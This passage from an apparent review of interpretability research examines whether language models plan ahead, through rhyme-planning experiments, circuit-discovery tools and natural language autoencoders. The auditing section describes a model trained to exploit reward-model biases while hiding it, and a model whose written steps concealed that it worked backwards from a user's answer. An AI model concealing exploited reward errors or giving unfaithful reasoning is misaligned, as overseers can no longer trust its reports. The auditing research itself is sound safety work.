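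The researchers tested the parts of this circuit separately. When they boosted the near-end features early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens sooner than usual. Some lines contained several rhymes in a row, such as "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed the same features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had always rhymed before, although the text remained fluent. Redirecting the attention of five heads also reduced rhyming, but by less.

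This is close to the improvisation that Anthropic's researchers had expected to find in Haiku. The model has the rhyme sound available from the first line, but mostly uses it near the end of the second.

A minority of couplets did show planning over a few words. For example, a feature for "night" was sometimes active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while the models continued children's stories, and the models sometimes wrote whole phrases that suited the word, such as "recurring dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, at most about 10% of outputs contained the word, adapted the wording before it and stayed coherent.

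### Does a rhyme sound count as a plan?

In *What's the plan?*, Jim Maar and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion. They describe implicit planning as universal and report it in models with as few as one billion parameters.

Their couplet experiment used ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight", with 105 first lines for each group. They steered as in their experiment with "a" and "an". To switch from "-ick" to "-ain", for example, they multiplied the average difference in activations between the two groups by 1.5 and added the result at a single token. For each pair of rhymes, they sampled 1,000 couplets.

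Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. The models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one, except for two base models that rhymed poorly even without steering. In one example, the first line described a house built of brick, and Gemma 2 9B continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards "-ain", it ended the line with "sun and rain" instead.

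This switch alone is weak evidence of planning, because the last word of the first line is part of the prompt and determines what the next line must rhyme with. Making "brick" look like a word ending in "-ain" is much like editing the prompt. The model would change its ending whether it planned the line or chose the rhyme only at the last moment. The same objection applies to Hanna and Ameisen's 40%, since they also steered at the end of the first line. The evidence for planning must therefore come from the words between the end of the first line and the final rhyme.

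To examine those words, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each finished couplet, deleted the last word of the second, and had the model fill it in again. In the brick example, the model would see only "And stood for years, enduring every". If it still tends to write a word like "trick", the earlier words in the line must lead towards that rhyme. All the models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original one.

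This test is more sensitive than Hanna and Ameisen's because there is no first line or steering to supply the rhyme. It is good evidence that the rhyme influences earlier words, but it doesn't show how much earlier, because one or two words just before the ending could produce the whole effect. For example, "rain" is an obvious choice after "enduring sun and".

The mechanism in Gemma 2 9B suggests that much of the influence comes late. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually have a substantial effect on the next word only near the end of the second line. In four examples, copying the two heads' steered activations into an unsteered run reproduced 59 to 93% of the steering's effect on the choice between two continuations. This mechanism looks much like the late lookup in Qwen-3, although the two papers describe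 their results very differently.

Haiku also differed in having features for particular words, "rabbit" and "habit", whereas most of this steering changes only the rhyme sound. Maar and colleagues therefore tried to steer between "light" and "night", which have the same rhyme sound. The probability of either word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. These figures are rough, because the steering was calculated from only a handful of examples and tested on one prompt, but they suggest that the larger model has some representation of the particular word.

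### Rhymes that probes can read but models don't use

The newline after the first line is a better place to look for a plan than that line's last word, because a newline has no rhyme of its own. Any rhyme information there must come from the model's processing of earlier tokens.

Nicole Ma and Nick Rui examined the newline after a couplet's first line in *Where's the Plan?*, using 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the word that would end the second line from the activations at one token, then tested them on another 200. They compared accuracy at the newline with accuracy at the next token, where the second line begins. If the activations at the newline held only general information about the text, the two accuracies should have been similar.

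In Gemma-3, the newline's advantage in probe accuracy rose from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest, on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the advantage was indistinguishable from zero in models up to 8 billion parameters but clear in the largest ones. As a control, the researchers trained similar probes on ordinary text, and eight tokens ahead these did no better than guesses based on word frequency. The rhyme information at the newline is therefore specific to tasks like this one.

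Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. They wrote five pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the newline's activations from one prompt into the other and checked which rhyme the model produced. Because the paired words have similar meanings, a change in the rhyme is more likely to come from the sound than from the topic.

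In Gemma-3-27B, the patch produced the other prompt's rhyme in 63% of samples at the most effective layer. The 95% confidence interval is wide (48 to 78%) because there were only five pairs, with rates ranging from 40 to 90%. Steering vectors based on many more lines succeeded 85 to 95% of the time over layers 30 to 40, so the effect is unlikely to be a quirk of the five pairs.

No other model showed an effect comparable to Gemma-3-27B's. Patching the newline at every layer at once produced the other rhyme in 67% of samples in Gemma-3-27B, but only 1% in Qwen3-32B, 2% in Llama-3.1-70B, and 7% or less in all the smaller models. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B could still be redirected by patching the last word of the first line, which worked in 76% and 75% of samples, respectively.

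These models' representation of the newline may contain the rhyme simply because attention copies information from the word just before it. A probe can read this copy even if nothing later in the network depends on it. In Llama-3.1-70B, the probe could often predict the rhyme, but editing the newline's representation to match a different rhyme almost never changed the rhyme the model produced.

The failed patches show that the newline can't override the last word, which is a slightly weaker claim than that the copy has no effect, because patching only the newline leaves the original word available to the model. But Ma and Rui found that patching the last word worked at every layer in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. In the later layers, the newline would already hold information about the old rhyme, yet the models still switched to the new one, so the last word determines their rhyme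 when the two positions conflict.

Maar and colleagues found a similar pattern with steering, which had a pronounced effect at the newline only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They also found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that is active on words ending in "-ight" and again at the newline after a first line with that rhyme. It is not active at the newline after the second line, when the couplet is complete. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the words but not at the newline. These are only two features, but each fits the steering results for its model.

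### Five attention heads in Gemma-3-27B

The newline can control the rhyme only if information about the rhyme reaches it from the last word before it. Ma and Rui ranked the attention heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the newline to that word. The top three heads put at least 95% of their attention on it.

Patching these three heads at the newline had almost no effect, but patching the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of samples. Three of the five are in layer 28 and two are in layer 30. When researchers patch too few heads, the rest probably still supply the original rhyme, which would explain why no single head mattered.

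In a stricter test to isolate the route through these heads, the researchers first ran the original prompt with only the last word's activations replaced and recorded the five heads' outputs at the newline. They then ran the prompt again without that replacement, inserting only the recorded outputs. The rhyme changed in 57% of samples, which is 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the newline in the best single layer. Control sets of heads and the MLP layers had no effect.

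This is strong evidence that a small group of heads carries the rhyme, but the exact number is less certain. Sets of five to nine heads gave rates between 44% and 57%, all from the same five prompt pairs.

Ma and Rui call the change around layer 30 a handoff. Patching the last word changes the rhyme in earlier layers but has much less effect in later ones, where patching the newline changes the rhyme instead. However, Maar and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B still rhymed and planned well when they blocked attention to the newline alone or to the last word alone. It failed only when they blocked both. The model therefore normally uses the newline, with the last word as a backup.

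Ma and Rui's patching experiment covers only forward planning. Their prompts already contain the first three words of the second line, and they scored only the rhyme, not whether the words before it suited it. Maar and colleagues also tested the fit of those earlier words, by refilling the last word. When they steered Gemma 3 27B at the newline, this and their other planning measures were close to those from steering at the last word. Based on both studies, this model is one of the closest known open-weight counterparts to Haiku, although it represents a rhyme sound at the newline more clearly than it represents a chosen word.

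### Changing the model just before it rhymes

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, followed Anthropic's method more closely, using cross-layer transcoders for two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. "Prolepsis" is his term for an early commitment that later layers don't reverse.

Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when given a single line, so Jacopin used four-line verses that begin with a finished couplet. In one verse, the couplet is followed by "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage", and the model has to supply the last word. Jacopin suppressed features for words like "about" and injected a feature for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" jumped to 46% when the injection was at the last token of the prompt, but stayed near 5 in 100 million for every earlier token.

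The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of the planning site in Haiku, but a July 2026 correction withdrew that part of the claim. In Haiku, the position with a causal effect is the newline, many tokens before the rhyme, but here it is the final token of the prompt. Jacopin now calls this position a "commitment site" and reports that later experiments, including some in which the model wrote the whole line, found no causal effect at the newline in either model.

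The effect at the final token is not evidence of planning. The next word is the rhyme itself, so the injected feature only has to promote the next token, and Jacopin selected features whose output directions point towards particular words. An injection at this point is too late for forward planning, which requires a gap of at least two tokens, and it leaves no words before the rhyme that could show backward planning. In Haiku, by contrast, the same kind of injection just before the last word had no effect.

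Jacopin's experiment still tests planning, because he also injected the feature at earlier tokens. If the model stored its choice of rhyme at the newline, injecting the feature there should have changed the ending, but it didn't. This result is more informative because injecting the feature at the final token did change the ending, which shows that the feature works.

That check is uneven, however. In Gemma, the effect was largest at the final token in 70% of the 136 combinations of prompt and injected word. But only nine combinations raised the word's probability to 10% or more, and 98 left it below one in a million. Most of these features hardly worked at any position, so their failure at the newline is weak evidence.

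*Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026), a later replication, avoids this problem by patching the newline directly. It uses pairs of verses that differ only in the rhyme set by the third line. The researchers copied the model's activations at the newline after that line from one verse into the other, first one layer at a time and then at all layers, and let the model write the whole fourth line. The fourth line did not switch to the other verse's rhyme. This failure can't be due to a poor transcoder or badly chosen features, because direct patching uses neither.

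The representations at the newline did differ between the paired verses, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925, and they contained information about which word had ended the third line. Ma and Rui found the same gap between available and used information in much larger models. As a control, the researchers patched a position in the middle of a line, where the paired verses are identical, and this changed nothing, as expected.

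Only Gemma rhymed often enough for the test, in 20 to 42% of lines. Llama 3.2 1B rhymed in at most 8%, too few to detect a change of rhyme. These results are good evidence against a planning site at the newline in a small Gemma model, but not against the Haiku result, because Ma and Rui had already found the effect in a larger model but not in small ones.

### Why the studies disagree

The table gives what appears to be the main reason for each disagreement. Some have more than one.

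| Question | Conflicting results | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do small models plan couplets? | Maar and colleagues: yes, from 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen: little planning even at 14 billion | Definitions: whether a modest pull towards a rhyme sound is enough |
| Do the earlier words suit the new rhyme? | Maar and colleagues: yes. Hanna and Ameisen: no clear improvement | Methods: only the former removed the first line and the steering |
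| Do large Qwen3 and Llama-3 models have a plan at the newline? | Probes suggest they do, but patching suggests they don't (Ma and Rui) | Methods: probes detect information whether or not the model uses it |
| Does the newline control the rhyme? | Yes in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B, no in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Models: the same kind of test gives different results |
| Do small models share Haiku's planning site? | Jacopin: yes in the first version, no after the correction | Definitions: the first version used the term for the final prompt token |
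| Can steering without a transcoder change the rhyme in a small model? | Maar and colleagues: yes. Jacopin: no, with six methods | Methods: different positions and scoring |

The last row concerns a claim that Jacopin has since narrowed. He had reported that only a transcoder could reveal planning, because six other methods never made the target word the model's top prediction. One of the six, like Maar and colleagues' method, added the difference between average activations. Jacopin added it at the final token of the prompt and aimed for one particular word, while Maar and colleagues added it at the last word of the first line and accepted any word with the right sound.

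The dispute over small models should be the easiest to settle because both groups tested Qwen-3, so the choice of models can't explain it. Someone could run Hanna and Ameisen's steering and then remove the first line before the model fills in the last word. Deleting the last three or four words instead of one would also help. If the models still completed the shortened lines with the intended rhyme, they would be planning further ahead than the late lookup suggests.

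The difference between Gemma and the other families is harder to explain, because neither size nor tokenization accounts for it alone. The newline controls the rhyme in a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters but not in a Llama model with 70 billion. Gemma treats the comma and the newline at the end of a line as separate tokens, whereas Qwen3 and Llama-3 combine them, and it stores more rhyming words as single tokens. But the 4- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 models divide text the same way as other Gemma models, and patching their newlines never changed the rhyme.

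## Automated and AI-assisted analysis

In most of the language-model studies described so far, people read the attribution graphs, named the features and decided which ones to change. Doing this by hand limits how much of a model they can study. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed hours to analyze even a few dozen words, and the written reasoning of modern models can run to thousands of words.

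Hanna and Ameisen computed graphs for 458 nouns in each of five Qwen-3 models, or 2,290 graphs for the choice between "a" and "an" alone. Reading them all at three hours each would take one person 6,870 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. They therefore relied on a rule to pick out the planning features.

### The cost of the auxiliary networks

A study like this needs little compute once the transcoders exist. Hanna and Ameisen's experiments take about a day on one large GPU and use roughly three terabytes of disk space.

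Training the transcoders takes much more compute. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes it as computationally intensive but gives no figure. For cross-layer transcoders, the compute needed grows with the model's depth because each feature needs a separate set of output weights for its own layer and every later one, while a feature in an ordinary transcoder always needs one set. In a model with 32 layers, a first-layer feature needs 32 sets and a last-layer feature needs one, so the average is 16.5. With 64 layers, the average is 32.5.

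Few research groups have trained transcoders for large models and released them. Those that Hanna and colleagues listed in late 2025 covered Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters), Llama-3.2 (1 billion) and Qwen-3 (up to 14 billion). In April 2026, Hanna and Ameisen wrote that large-scale work on such circuits was still scarce because of a lack of open transcoders. The shortage also kept them from comparing Qwen-3 with similarly capable models from other families, which matters because the couplet results differ so much between families.

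Natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a written description and the description back into an activation, take a lot of compute to train and use. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the main stage of training one for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. Each description runs to about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript at a single layer means generating five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts.

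### Finding the parts that matter

Researchers began by automating the search for relevant components. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) breaks the usual manual work into steps. A researcher picks a behaviour, writes prompts that produce it and chooses a way to measure it. They then decide what to count as a component, such as an attention head or a single neuron. Next, they run a long series of patching experiments to remove every connection the behaviour doesn't need. Finally, they explain what the remaining parts do.

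The ACDC algorithm automates only the patching. It starts at the model's output and works back towards the input. At each connection, it replaces the activation with one from a prompt where the behaviour is absent, and measures how much this increases the output's divergence from the full model's output. If the increase is below a threshold, ACDC deletes the connection permanently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the divergence is currently 0.10 and the threshold is 0.01. Removing one connection raises the divergence to 0.104, so ACDC deletes it. Removing another raises it to 0.16, so ACDC keeps that connection.

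Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a number above 17. Other researchers had already worked out the circuit for this task by hand. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. All 68 were in the manual circuit, and ACDC found all five of that circuit's component types.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, overstates ACDC's result when it credits the method with rediscovering complete circuits without human intervention. Finding every type of component does not mean finding every connection, and people still chose the task, the prompts, the components and the threshold. These choices matter a great deal, and Conmy and colleagues report that the method is not robust and fails at some settings.

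ACDC would be somewhat useful for studying couplets. Given pairs of first lines with different rhymes, it could search a whole model for attention heads like the five that carry the rhyme to the newline in Gemma-3-27B. But it would not show that the information carried by the heads it finds is about rhyme.

### Labelling and grouping features

The circuit-tracer library automates more of the work and analyzes features instead of whole heads. Given a model, its transcoders and a prompt, it computes, prunes and displays the attribution graph, and runs any interventions the user specifies. It handles models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source tools. The Neuronpedia website also lets people run it on two small models without writing code.

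To test the software, Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2-2B. The model gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and strengthened the "California" ones, "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30% and "Austin" fell to 9%. The software did the calculations, but the researchers still found and labelled the "Texas" features themselves. They describe labelling and grouping features as "highly manual processes". Nobody yet knows how to combine the graphs from many prompts into one account of how a model does a task.

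Labelling is the easier of the two tasks to automate. Neuronpedia offers feature labels written by a language model, and the usual method is to show that model the texts on which a feature is most active. Researchers have not agreed on how to judge whether such a label is correct.

A fixed rule is more transparent. To find rhyme features in Qwen-3, Hanna and Ameisen looked at the ten tokens that activate each feature most. The tokens had to be short, they could not mostly be the same word, and at least seven had to start with the same vowel or end with the same consonant. Most of the features it selected were relevant to rhyme, but the rule missed a fair number of rhyme features. That could help explain why their steering changed the rhyme only about 40% of the time, since the missed features would still have encoded the old rhyme. Writing such a rule also requires researchers to know in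 advance what kind of feature they are looking for.

### A detector for planning

Nainani and colleagues went a step further and automated the test for planning itself. Gemma-2-2B has far too many combinations of feature, layer and position to test one by one, so their detector narrows them down in stages:

1. Circuit discovery. The detector estimates how much each combination contributes to the next token. It keeps the smallest set that recovers at least 60% of the model's original prediction when everything else is zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000.
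2. The future-token test. It converts each feature's output direction into scores for every token in the vocabulary, and keeps the feature only if a token that the model goes on to write is near the top. Features at the same layer and position that point to the same later token form a cluster, with about 50 members on average.
3. The precursor test. It subtracts a whole cluster at several strengths, and the cluster passes if this changes the wording from the next token on and removes the later token.
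4. The earliest moment. For clusters that pass, it works backwards to find the first position where the plan has an effect.
5. The check for improvisation. It tests the remaining features again just before the model writes the later token. A feature that affects the token only at this point counts as improvisation.

In the first stage, the detector uses gradients, because running the model once for every combination would take far too long. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as an activation changes. If an activation of 3 has a gradient of 0.2, setting it to zero should lower the output by about 0.6. The gradient can change as the activation falls to zero, so a more accurate version averages the gradient over ten points along the way.

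Given the carrot couplet from the Haiku study, the instruction-tuned Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The detector found no planning at any point in the line. The researchers then inspected the circuit for "habit" by hand and found one group of features for speech sounds and another for compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features for "habit" itself mattered only at the last word. The model seems to have improvised the rhyme, combining sound and meaning only at the end of the line. This is only one couplet, but the later patching experiments on a small Gemma model support the same conclusion.

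For code, Nainani and colleagues used 60 short Python problems that the tuned model solves. One problem requires sorting a list of pairs by the second item. The model does this by writing a comma and then an instruction that ends in "x[1]" (Python counts from zero, so 1 means the second item). When the model was about to write the comma, features for "1" were already active. Subtracting them made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

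The detector labelled 13 of the 60 problems as planning and 11 as improvisation. The other 36 received neither label. The base model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. Nainani and colleagues conclude that tuning refines planning but doesn't create it. The base model might also have done worse on the planning problems just because they are harder.

The most convincing result comes from a problem that the base model got wrong. The task was to compute tetrahedral numbers, whose formula is n(n+1)(n+2)/6. The base model had features for the "2" in this formula, but also for a minus sign that belongs to an incorrect formula. When the researchers subtracted the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula, which random damage to the model would rarely cause.

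The same problem also produced a planning label that looks wrong. In the tuned model, the detector traced the plan for "2" to a feature at the word "find" in the prompt. That word appears to come straight after "Write a function to", before the prompt names the problem. Activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the model could not have chosen a formula there. Subtracting the feature did make the model switch to a method that fails, but the subtraction must have had that effect for some other reason.

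Some of the other labels may be coincidences. Tokens like "1" and "2" are common in code, so a feature can easily have one of them among its top ten tokens. Nainani and colleagues found features that passed both tests even though nine of their top ten tokens were unrelated to the task.

The detector can also miss real plans. It would miss a plan for a rhyme sound rather than a specific word, unless the final word ranked near the top for one of the features. It requires the next token to change, so it would miss a plan that affects only later wording. It excludes any word already in the prompt. Because the circuit only has to recover 60% of the prediction, a planning feature could also be in the part that the first stage discards. So "no planning" in the poem means that this test found none, and the case for improvisation depends partly on the manual inspection.

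### AI agents as investigators

The detector follows a fixed procedure. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and decides what to try next, so it could in principle take over the remaining stages, from proposing a hypothesis to testing it.

In 2025 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic built an agent of this kind to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agent could succeed when it had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but it failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the documents behind the misbehaviour. The autoencoder may therefore have mostly been a way to search the training data.

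In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a new agent the same task. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on invented documents about a fake Oxford study. The study lists 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias is giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

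The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, can talk to the target and, depending on the condition, use natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders or a search of the training data. It wins only if its report establishes that the target has learned that its odd habits exploit documented errors in reward models. Listing the habits is not enough.

| Access to the target's training data | Result |
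|---|---|
| None, without natural language autoencoders | wins less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools |
| None, with natural language autoencoders | wins 12 to 15% of the time |
| Pretraining data only | search alone does well, and the autoencoders add nothing |
| All training data | natural language autoencoders raise the win rate |

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that the agent's success rate rose from under 3% to 12% or more. This is a real improvement, but the agent still fails about six times in seven. A typical successful agent gets the target to put chocolate in a recipe, reads the descriptions of the activations along the response, and finds mentions of "known reward model biases". The autoencoders did little to help the agent find more of the odd habits.

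Some features of the set-up made the task easier. The researchers read activations from just before the middle of the model because earlier work had located the relevant feature there. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read, and at a later layer the descriptions included individual biases but never reward models. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer Anthropic production model, graded the reports under rules the researchers had changed to give more credit for evidence from the target's internals. The change was reasonable because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it favors agents that can examine those internals.

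The winning agents recovered a hidden tendency and the knowledge behind it. The task didn't require finding a planning mechanism, and a report could win without explaining how the target gets from a recipe request to chocolate. Natural language autoencoders alone could not have supplied that explanation, because they describe what an activation contains at one point, but not the algorithm that produced it or how later layers use it. An agent looking for backward planning would also have to change the activation and check whether the earlier words adapt.

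### Checking machine-written explanations

The main objection to automated analysis is that a language model can write a plausible explanation of almost anything. If a person needs hours to check each explanation, automation only shifts the work from finding explanations to checking them, and people may accept wrong ones because they read well.

Natural language autoencoders can produce false descriptions. For the carrot couplet, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such false statements at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce it. General themes were right more often than details, and a statement that recurred over several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. These patterns come from statements about the input text, which can be checked against the text itself. No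 one knows whether they also hold for statements about a model's plans, which are the ones that matter here.

The network that writes the descriptions also starts as a copy of the model under study. It might infer from its own training that a line about a carrot is likely to end in "rabbit", even if the activation contains only the rhyme sound. This matters a lot for claims about where a model stores a plan, though hardly at all for an auditor looking for hidden knowledge.

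Interventions are the most direct check, and software can run thousands of them, but they still need careful design. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing the carrot couplet, the description of its activations at the newline named "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time. But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering may simply have made the model more likely to write that word.

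They avoided this problem in another experiment. The user asked for an odd number, but the prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Opus 4.6 choose odd numbers more often, and steering in a random direction had less effect. The edit did not name the intended output, so the result can't come from promoting a word. However, the experiment is fragile, and the researchers could not readily reproduce it on the public version of the model.

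Researchers can also check an explanation by testing its predictions about cases nobody has examined yet, sometimes with little effort. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had decided early that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. For couplets, an agent could take a hundred new first lines and predict, for each, which word the model has planned at the newline and how the couplet will end if that word is suppressed. A program could then score both predictions without anyone reading the explanations.

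A third check is to try the tool on a network whose mechanism is known. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC this way on tiny transformers built to carry out a given algorithm. ACDC did badly when it patched in activations from other inputs, but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros. If the mechanism had been unknown, the researchers could not have told which result to believe.

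The Sokoban network could play the same role for planning. An agent could try to recover the network's planning mechanism without seeing the channel labels that Taufeeque and colleagues worked out, and a program could compare its answer with theirs. Their labels don't cover every channel, so a mismatch would not always be the agent's mistake.

The agent may also have been trained on the Sokoban papers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 as their investigator because it had no knowledge of the model it was to audit. Researchers could retrain the Sokoban network from a different initialization, which would probably change the role of each channel and make the published labels useless. But an agent trained on the papers would still have information about what kind of mechanism to expect, so a network trained on an unpublished puzzle would be a fairer test.

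## Where the small and large networks agree and differ

The table compares the main cases. "Foresight" is how far ahead researchers tested, so a network may look further ahead than its entry shows. Most of the language models had further training after learning to predict text.

| Network | Parameters | Trained on | Task studied | Foresight tested | Plan found? | Does it drive behaviour? | Algorithm known? |
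|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | 1.3 million | rewards from Sokoban | Sokoban | up to 50 moves | yes | yes | mostly |
| Leela, without search | 109 million | a search's move choices | chess puzzles | third to seventh move | yes, for one decision | yes | partly |
| Cheese-maze network | 3.5 million | rewards from mazes | mazes as images | none | only a goal | the goal does | no |
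| Text-maze transformers | 19 million | written maze solutions | mazes as text | none | only a map | the map does | only how they build the map |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | text | "a" or "an"; couplets | one word; one line | yes for a word, rarely for a line | yes for a word | partly |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27 billion | text | couplets | one line | yes, a rhyme sound | yes | partly |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | undisclosed | text | couplets | one line | yes | yes | partly |
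| Claude Opus 4.6 | undisclosed | text | couplets | one line | yes, in machine-written descriptions | in about half of attempts | no |

Only the Sokoban network comes close to a "yes" in all of the last three columns. In the language models, researchers can often identify the plan and locate it, but they know much less about how the model arrives at it.

### The gap in size, breadth and time

Gemma-3-27B has about 21,000 times as many parameters as the Sokoban network, but the difference in the range of tasks they perform may matter more. The Sokoban network only plays Sokoban, so an account of its path channels covers most of what it does. A complete account of how a language model plans couplets would cover a tiny part of what that model does, and it might not apply when the same model writes a recipe.

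The gap in foresight is larger still. In a couplet, the planned word comes about eight tokens after the newline, while current agents complete tasks that take people hours. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It gave a lower bound because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It also described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

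An agent could have a time horizon of 16 hours without planning 16 hours ahead, since it might finish a long task by making hundreds of short-sighted choices and correcting the bad ones.

Agents also write much of their plan as text. An agent fixing a bug might write that it will reproduce the error, find the faulty function, change it and run the tests. It can read that list again an hour later, so its activations don't have to hold the whole plan. They may only have to hold the part up to the next written note, which is closer in length to a line of verse.

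The written plan still depends on internal processing. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a user's suggested answer, its written steps looked like an ordinary calculation, and only its activations showed where the number had come from. An agent's to-do list could also be worked out backwards from a conclusion without the text showing it.

### Preparing for later tokens

A model can hold information that helps with later tokens without having a plan. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed two explanations for this. In "pre-caching", the model computes information for later tokens that is no use for the next one. With "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to help with later ones too.

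They separated the two by changing how a model learns. Let ℓ<sub>j</sub> be the model's error at position *j*. Ordinary training adjusts the computation at position *i* to reduce ℓ<sub>i</sub> and every later ℓ<sub>j</sub>, because later positions read the activations at *i* through attention. "Myopic" training adjusts that computation only to reduce ℓ<sub>i</sub>. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training never adjusts it to make them more useful to later tokens. The difference in error between the ordinary and myopic models measures how much pre-caching helps.

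Wu and colleagues first built a task that is hard to do without pre-caching. A two-layer transformer reads random numbers and must sometimes output the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. A network this small struggles to compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and add them up later. The ordinary network did this, and a probe found the sine of each number at that number's position, where it was not yet useful. When the sum was required 30% of the time, the ordinary network's error was 0.003 and the myopic network's was 1.03. Always answering zero would have given an error of 1.26.

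On ordinary text, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters had an error of 3.28 with ordinary training and only slightly more, 3.40, with myopic training. A model that could not use earlier tokens at all scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. This suggests that GPT-2 relies mostly on breadcrumbs, which are features computed to predict the next token that also help predict later ones.

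Wu and colleagues tested models from the Pythia family, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap grew with size. This evidence is weaker because the models had already had ordinary training, so the gap may have grown only because larger models had more pre-caching to unlearn. The training sequences were also only 64 tokens long, too short to reveal preparation over longer stretches.

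Planning can involve breadcrumbs as well as pre-caching. In "an accountant", the "accountant" feature helps predict "an", the next token, so it counts as a breadcrumb, yet it meets both conditions for planning. The "rabbit" features at Haiku's newline probably do little to predict "His", the next word, so they look more like pre-caching. A small gap for GPT-2 is therefore compatible with planning one word ahead, but makes it less likely that GPT-2 gains much from storing distant words.

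### Blocks, paths and mazes

Planning puzzles make it easier to compare language models with game networks because a puzzle has a correct answer and a known number of steps.

*Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt that used Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of coloured blocks. Suppose white sits on gray, and the goal is to have gray on black. The plan is to pick up white, put it on the table, pick up gray and put it on black. The researchers fine-tuned two models with seven billion parameters, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, to fill in the missing colours in plans of up to six steps. On the hardest puzzles, the models got 61% and 63% of plans completely right.

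Probes on activations at the first step predicted the sixth step with 51% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing among six colours. But the prompt states the goal, and the last step often completes it. In the example, the last answer is "black", which a probe could recover from a representation of "gray on black" even if the model had planned no moves. The 51% is also the best result across layers, and the test set had only about 80 puzzles.

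Men and colleagues then hid the colours in all the earlier steps from the model's attention and made those in one step visible again. Making only the second step visible raised the probability of the correct sixth step by 0.24. They took this as evidence that the model considers more than the next move. But a player that considered only the next move would also need the earlier moves to know where the blocks are now. The test shows that the model uses its written history, but only the probes provide evidence that it had chosen the sixth step in advance.

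#### Paths the model does not take

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided ordinary probes, because a probe can learn to do part of the task itself. They trained transformers of the same design as GPT-3 Small on several tasks, then used an auxiliary network to compress groups of activations into a limited set of codes. They measured how much one code reveals about another with mutual information:

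*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)) ]

If *A* and *B* each have two equally likely values and always match, their mutual information is one bit. If they are independent, it is zero.

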